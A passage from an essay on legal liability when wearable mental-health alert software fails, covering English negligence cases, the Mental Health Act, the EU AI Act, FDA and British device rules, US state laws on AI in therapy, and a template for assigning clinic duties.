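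That reply works for a psychiatrist who knows the patient, can see the data and has time to call, but it works less well for the night nurse. A doctor usually orders a test for a reason, knows roughly how often it is wrong and can repeat it, whereas the nurse receives alerts she didn't ask for, at a rate she can't control. Medicine has also never put all the blame on the person who reads the result. For example, a laboratory is accountable if it mixes up two blood samples.

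Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that American pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software flies it, and that courts have consistently upheld this. The rule is easier to defend for a pilot, who has trained for failures and can switch the autopilot off, than for a reviewer who can't overrule a protocol.

The English case of *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* shows how a court can divide responsibility for misleading monitor readings. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave false oxygen readings and the baby received too much oxygen. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the junior had done enough by asking a senior colleague to check his work, but that the senior was negligent for missing the mistake. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial because the claimant hadn't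 proved that the oxygen caused the baby's blindness. A reviewer working alone at night may have no one to ask, and so may lack the protection the junior had.

### What each party controls

The table separates what each party could have done in four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Reviewer or clinician | Health service | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert unread overnight | Whether to open it, if on duty | Staffing, backup and what it promised patients | Whether the system passes unread alerts to someone else |
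| True alert dismissed | The judgement and the recorded reason | Workload, access to records and rechecking | Wording, the data on display and published error rates |
| False alert followed by forced admission | Whether to speak to the patient first; the doctors' examination | The rule for missed calls and access to crisis plans | Default threshold and any label such as "danger" |
| Missed episode | Often nothing, because no alert arrived | What it told the patient and how it handled gaps in the data | Claims about sensitivity and warnings about missing data |

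To win a negligence claim, a patient or family generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused harm. In England, a professional usually meets the standard if a responsible body of colleagues would have acted the same way (*Bolam*, 1957), provided that their view withstands logical analysis (*Bolitho*, 1997). In the United States, the standard is broadly what a reasonably careful professional would have done, though it varies by state.

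None of the judgments discussed here concerned a wearable or an automated alert about mental illness. Applying them to either is a prediction, and a court might disagree.

### An alert unread overnight

The software raises an emergency alert about a man at 2 a.m. on Sunday. Nobody opens it until Monday morning, and by then he has killed himself.

A court would first ask whether the service had taken on a duty to read alerts at night, which depends heavily on what it offered. A service that told patients plainly that nobody reads alerts at weekends, and gave them a crisis number, is in a much stronger position than one that advertised round-the-clock monitoring. If there was a duty, the court would ask whether a reasonable service would have had somebody on shift and a backup in case that person was busy. A clinician who was off duty and asleep at home has probably not breached any duty. The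 manufacturer's position depends on whether the system delivered the alert and whether it warned that the alert was still unread.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor negligently failed to see a night watchman who was vomiting. The man died of arsenic poisoning, but his widow lost the case because treatment would have come too late anyway. Under English negligence law, the claimant must show a probability above 50% that proper care would have prevented the harm. If staff reach 70% of the people they ring, and a call prevents 17% of suicide attempts, the probability that ringing would have prevented an attempt is about 12% (0.70 × 0.17). A court would look at the individual patient's circumstances rather than averages, but such figures suggest that many families would lose even where the service was clearly at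 fault.

Human rights law can help some of those families. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that a trust had breached the right to life of a 24-year-old voluntary patient who killed herself after doctors allowed her home. Expert evidence put her risk of suicide at about 5% when she left hospital and 20% two days later, and the court considered this a real and immediate risk. Most suicide alerts indicate a risk far below 5%, so an alert alone would seldom establish a risk of that kind. *Rabone* also concerned a hospital patient, and it is much less certain that the same duty covers someone who wears a monitored watch at home.

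### A true alert dismissed

If a reviewer dismisses an alert for depression and the patient is in hospital a week later, a court has to judge the dismissal on what the reviewer knew at the time, however bad it looks in hindsight. If five in six alerts are false, dismissing one that turns out to be true is not in itself negligent.

If a service is sued over a dismissed alert, the reviewer's recorded reason for dismissing it could decide the case. A note such as "Spoke to patient, new baby, sleeping in shifts, will ring again Thursday" describes a judgement that a responsible colleague might share. If the reviewer only clicked "dismiss", the service has almost nothing to defend. "Most of them are wrong" is a poor reason when a five-minute phone call could have settled the question, and a court applying *Bolitho* might reject it even if every reviewer in the clinic dismissed alerts on that basis.

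It isn't clear whose practice a court would use for comparison. The *Bolam* test relies on a body of professionals with experience of the task, and very few professionals have reviewed alerts from wearables. Expert witnesses would probably argue from related work, such as suicide-risk alerts in medical records or remote heart monitoring.

The service may also be at fault if it gave the reviewer too many alerts, or if it knew from rechecking that she missed one real episode in five and did nothing. The manufacturer may share the blame if the screen hid the data she needed or the company overstated the software's accuracy. A claimant would want the log as evidence on all of these points.

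### A false alert and a forced admission

An alert for mania leads a reviewer to call a crisis team, and doctors detain a woman who turns out to be exhausted but well.

In England, an alert alone is not enough to detain someone. The Mental Health Act 1983 normally requires an application, usually from a specially approved professional, and recommendations from two doctors who have personally examined the patient. A court would ask whether they made their own assessment or relied on the alert instead, which is a form of automation bias. The detention can be lawful even if the diagnosis was wrong, provided they followed the Act and had reasonable grounds for their opinion.

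The Act also makes it harder to sue individuals than organisations. Section 139 protects people who carry out the Act's procedures unless they acted in bad faith or without reasonable care, and a patient needs the High Court's permission to bring a civil claim against them. That protection does not cover NHS trusts. A claimant suing the trust could also challenge the rule under which a crisis team was sent to a woman who had missed three calls.

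The U.S. Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) that a state can't confine someone for mental illness alone if they are not dangerous and can live safely outside an institution. Even an accurate alert for mania would not justify confining such a person by itself.

The manufacturer would probably argue that the doctors' examination broke the link between its mistake and the detention. That defence is good if the doctors assessed the woman afresh, but weaker if the software had flagged her to them as dangerous and they had no way to check the claim. The cases above don't settle how a court would divide the blame.

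### A missed episode

A clinic tells a man with bipolar disorder that it is monitoring his watch data. He becomes manic, no alert appears, and he loses his savings. His wife had noticed he was talking fast but assumed the clinic would call.

The argument about final decisions is weakest in this case because no clinician made a decision about an alert, so it gives no basis for holding anyone accountable. Yet the clinic made several relevant choices, including what it told the man and whether anyone would notice that his watch had stopped sending data.

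The closest English case is *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). An emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the trust had a duty to take reasonable care not to give misleading information about waiting times, and that he would have stayed if he had known the truth.

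In a monitoring case, a court could likewise ask whether the clinic's words led the man or his wife to delay seeking help, and whether they would have acted sooner if they had known that the software misses three episodes in ten. A careful warning would help the clinic because it changes what patients rely on. A disclaimer would help less, because under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 a business in England can't use a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Lost savings, which aren't personal injury, would be harder to recover.

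A patient may also be able to sue the manufacturer for a defective product without proving negligence. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates this kind of software, and it is unclear whether software alone counts as a product under the Act. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and recognised psychological harm, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Even under the directive, a missed episode doesn't prove a defect, because software that misses 30% of episodes may be working as its manufacturer described.

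### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates both the company that develops a system, which it calls the "provider", and the organisation that uses it, the "deployer". A clinic is normally a deployer. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to build in human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

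The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, here the clinic, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the test of whether a reviewer really decides, although it does not mention time. The clinic must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately, first to the company and then to the authorities. It must stop using the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health or safety.

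These duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most mental health alerts should fall under the 2028 date. The 2027 date could apply to products that count as emotion recognition or emergency patient triage, which are both in Annex III. Lawyers will probably disagree about whether inferring depression from a person's pulse counts as emotion recognition.

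The Act will also exempt high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore buy alert software in July 2028, leave its design unchanged, and never have to give its reviewers the support that Article 26 requires. Ordinary device, data protection and negligence law would still apply.

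### American device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device unless it meets all four conditions of an exemption for clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions, but it is not legally binding. The table applies the conditions to two kinds of alert. Its conclusions are inferences, since the FDA has not ruled on these examples.

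| Condition for exemption | Watch that infers a relapse from continuous pulse data | Monthly list of high-risk patients from medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse a signal or a pattern of repeated measurements | Fails | Passes |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Fails, because the guidance treats such data as a signal or pattern | Passes |
| Supports a professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Fails if it states that the patient is relapsing | Probably passes if it prompts a review of care |
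| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Fails if the decision is urgent | Depends on what the screen explains |

Software that fails any one condition loses the exemption, so the watch would be a device. The guidance gives a closely similar example of software that analyses heart rate, perspiration and other signals from wearables to detect a heart attack or an episode of narcolepsy. Alerts sent to patients or relatives also fall outside the exemption, which covers only software for health professionals.

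Simpler software might be exempt. One exempt example takes the average daily steps of a patient with lung disease and gives the clinician a list of follow-up options, with a warning about days of missing data. A similar display for a patient with depression might also be exempt if it left the diagnosis to the clinician.

The fourth condition affects who is accountable. The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review a recommendation when the decision is urgent, because there is unlikely to be enough time and automation bias gets worse under pressure. The agency therefore rejects the argument's first premise for urgent alerts, which frighten people most, and puts duties on the manufacturer instead of treating the clinician's judgement as a sufficient safeguard.

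Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left open when a decision becomes "time critical", and that the agency's overall approach to such software has not changed. In the FDA's examples, a prediction of future heart trouble is potentially exempt, while a prediction for the next 24 hours is a device. A 30-day suicide-risk score falls between the two.

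Regulating software as a medical device doesn't settle who pays after an injury, but it can protect the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most software takes an easier route to market, so claims over it are generally less likely to be blocked.

### British device law

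In Great Britain, software is a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat disease, including mental illness. An app sold only to improve sleep may fall outside these rules, but one sold to detect relapse from the same sensor data would fall within them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules and published guidance in 2025 on how they apply to digital mental health products. The EU's AI Act does not apply to a clinic in Great Britain.

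Britain's classification system, which is based on a 1993 EU directive, has put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers assess their own products. A British clinic therefore can't assume from a conformity mark that anyone independent has tested the alerts.

Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to watch for problems after sale. They must report most serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, and deaths within ten. The MHRA's advice on software includes indirect harm, such as delayed treatment because the software gave wrong information. NHS organisations must follow a safety standard, DCB0160, when they introduce health software. It requires them to have a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and to keep a log of hazards and how they control them.

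With this many bodies involved, each can assume another is in charge. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) accuses regulators of passing responsibility for ward cameras to one another. It reports that NHS England referred ten trusts to the Care Quality Commission only after the campaign did its own review. Stop Oxevision is a party to the dispute, but a group of patients shouldn't have had to check whether trusts were following national advice.

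### American state laws on AI in therapy

By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). An alert system is not a chatbot, but some of these laws also restrict how professionals use AI.

Illinois has the strictest law, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". A psychologist in Chicago who used a watch to detect depression would appear to break the law, even if the watch was accurate and she checked its results carefully. The Act allows AI to analyse anonymised data on clients' progress if a professional reviews the results, but an alert is useless unless somebody knows which client it concerns. Each violation can lead to a fine of up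 to $10,000.

The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so a psychiatrist in the same clinic might be free to use the watch. But another clause allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Read together, the two would stop psychiatrists from providing therapy, which the legislature can hardly have meant. A clinic in Illinois would need legal advice before relying on this omission.

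Colorado's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) bars AI from generating treatment recommendations unless a professional reviews and approves them. The law took effect on 12 August 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). An earlier version of the bill also banned AI from detecting mental states, but the official summary of the final act does not include that ban. An alert that reports a change in sleep may therefore be acceptable, while one that recommends a higher dose needs a professional's approval.

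Nevada's 2025 law prohibits mental health providers from using AI to deliver care but allows administrative uses, including analysing data for operational purposes, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Providers must independently check the accuracy of what the software produces. A message that a watch has stopped sending data seems administrative, but an alert for depression seems like care, so using one in Nevada without legal advice would be risky.

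California considered a similar rule in Senate Bill 903, which would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

Illinois allows professionals to use AI for support tasks only if they keep "full responsibility" for its output, and a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) describes the same condition there. Breaking Colorado's AI rules is also grounds for action against the professional's licence. These conditions protect patients from clinics that would let software work unsupervised. But they don't in themselves entitle the professional to the additional time, better data or authority to refuse that a reviewer needs before full responsibility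 is fair. Without these, the law could create the crumple zone that Elish describes. Article 26 is better on this point because it requires the organisation to equip the person it puts in charge.

### Writing the duties down

A clinic can write down who does what before it switches alerts on, without waiting for 2028. The entries below would suit a clinic with night cover.

| Duty | What the document should name | Example |
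|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One person for every hour that the service claims to cover | The duty nurse, by name, who has accepted the shift |
| Deputy | Who takes over, and what triggers the handover | The on-call psychiatrist, whom the system pages if an emergency alert is unopened after five minutes |
| Response time | The deadline, and when the clock starts | A call within 15 minutes of the software raising an emergency alert; other alerts by the end of the next working day |
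| Authority to override | What the reviewer may refuse or change | The nurse may dismiss any alert, or hold back a welfare check, and records why |
| Log | What staff record, and how long the clinic keeps it | The alert, the data on display, the decision, the reason and the times, kept as long as the clinical record |
| Reporting errors | Who reports, to whom and by when | The nurse tells the safety officer the same day; the officer tells the manufacturer and any regulator, and can suspend the alerts |

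Listing "the clinical team" as the reviewer is not enough, because each member can assume that someone else has opened the alert. The reviewer's deputy needs the same access to records, because without it the deputy can't judge an alert that is handed over.

The nurse must have real authority to override an alert. If she holds back a police visit for a good reason and the patient is later harmed, the clinic should review her reasoning before considering discipline. Otherwise, staff will learn to send the police every time. She also needs a way to declare that the queue has become unsafe, and the document should name the manager who must then find help or restrict the service.

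Six months is too short a time to keep the log, even though it will satisfy the minimum in Article 26. People in England usually have three years to start an injury claim, and longer if they were children or lacked mental capacity. A clinic that deletes the log after six months could lose the only evidence that its nurse acted sensibly.

The manufacturer should sign the parts of the written agreement that depend on it, including how quickly it will report a fault and how much notice it will give before changing the software. The manager who sets staffing levels should sign too, since a nurse with 40 alerts is unlikely to meet a 15-minute deadline for each. Patients should receive a plain-language copy of the response times.
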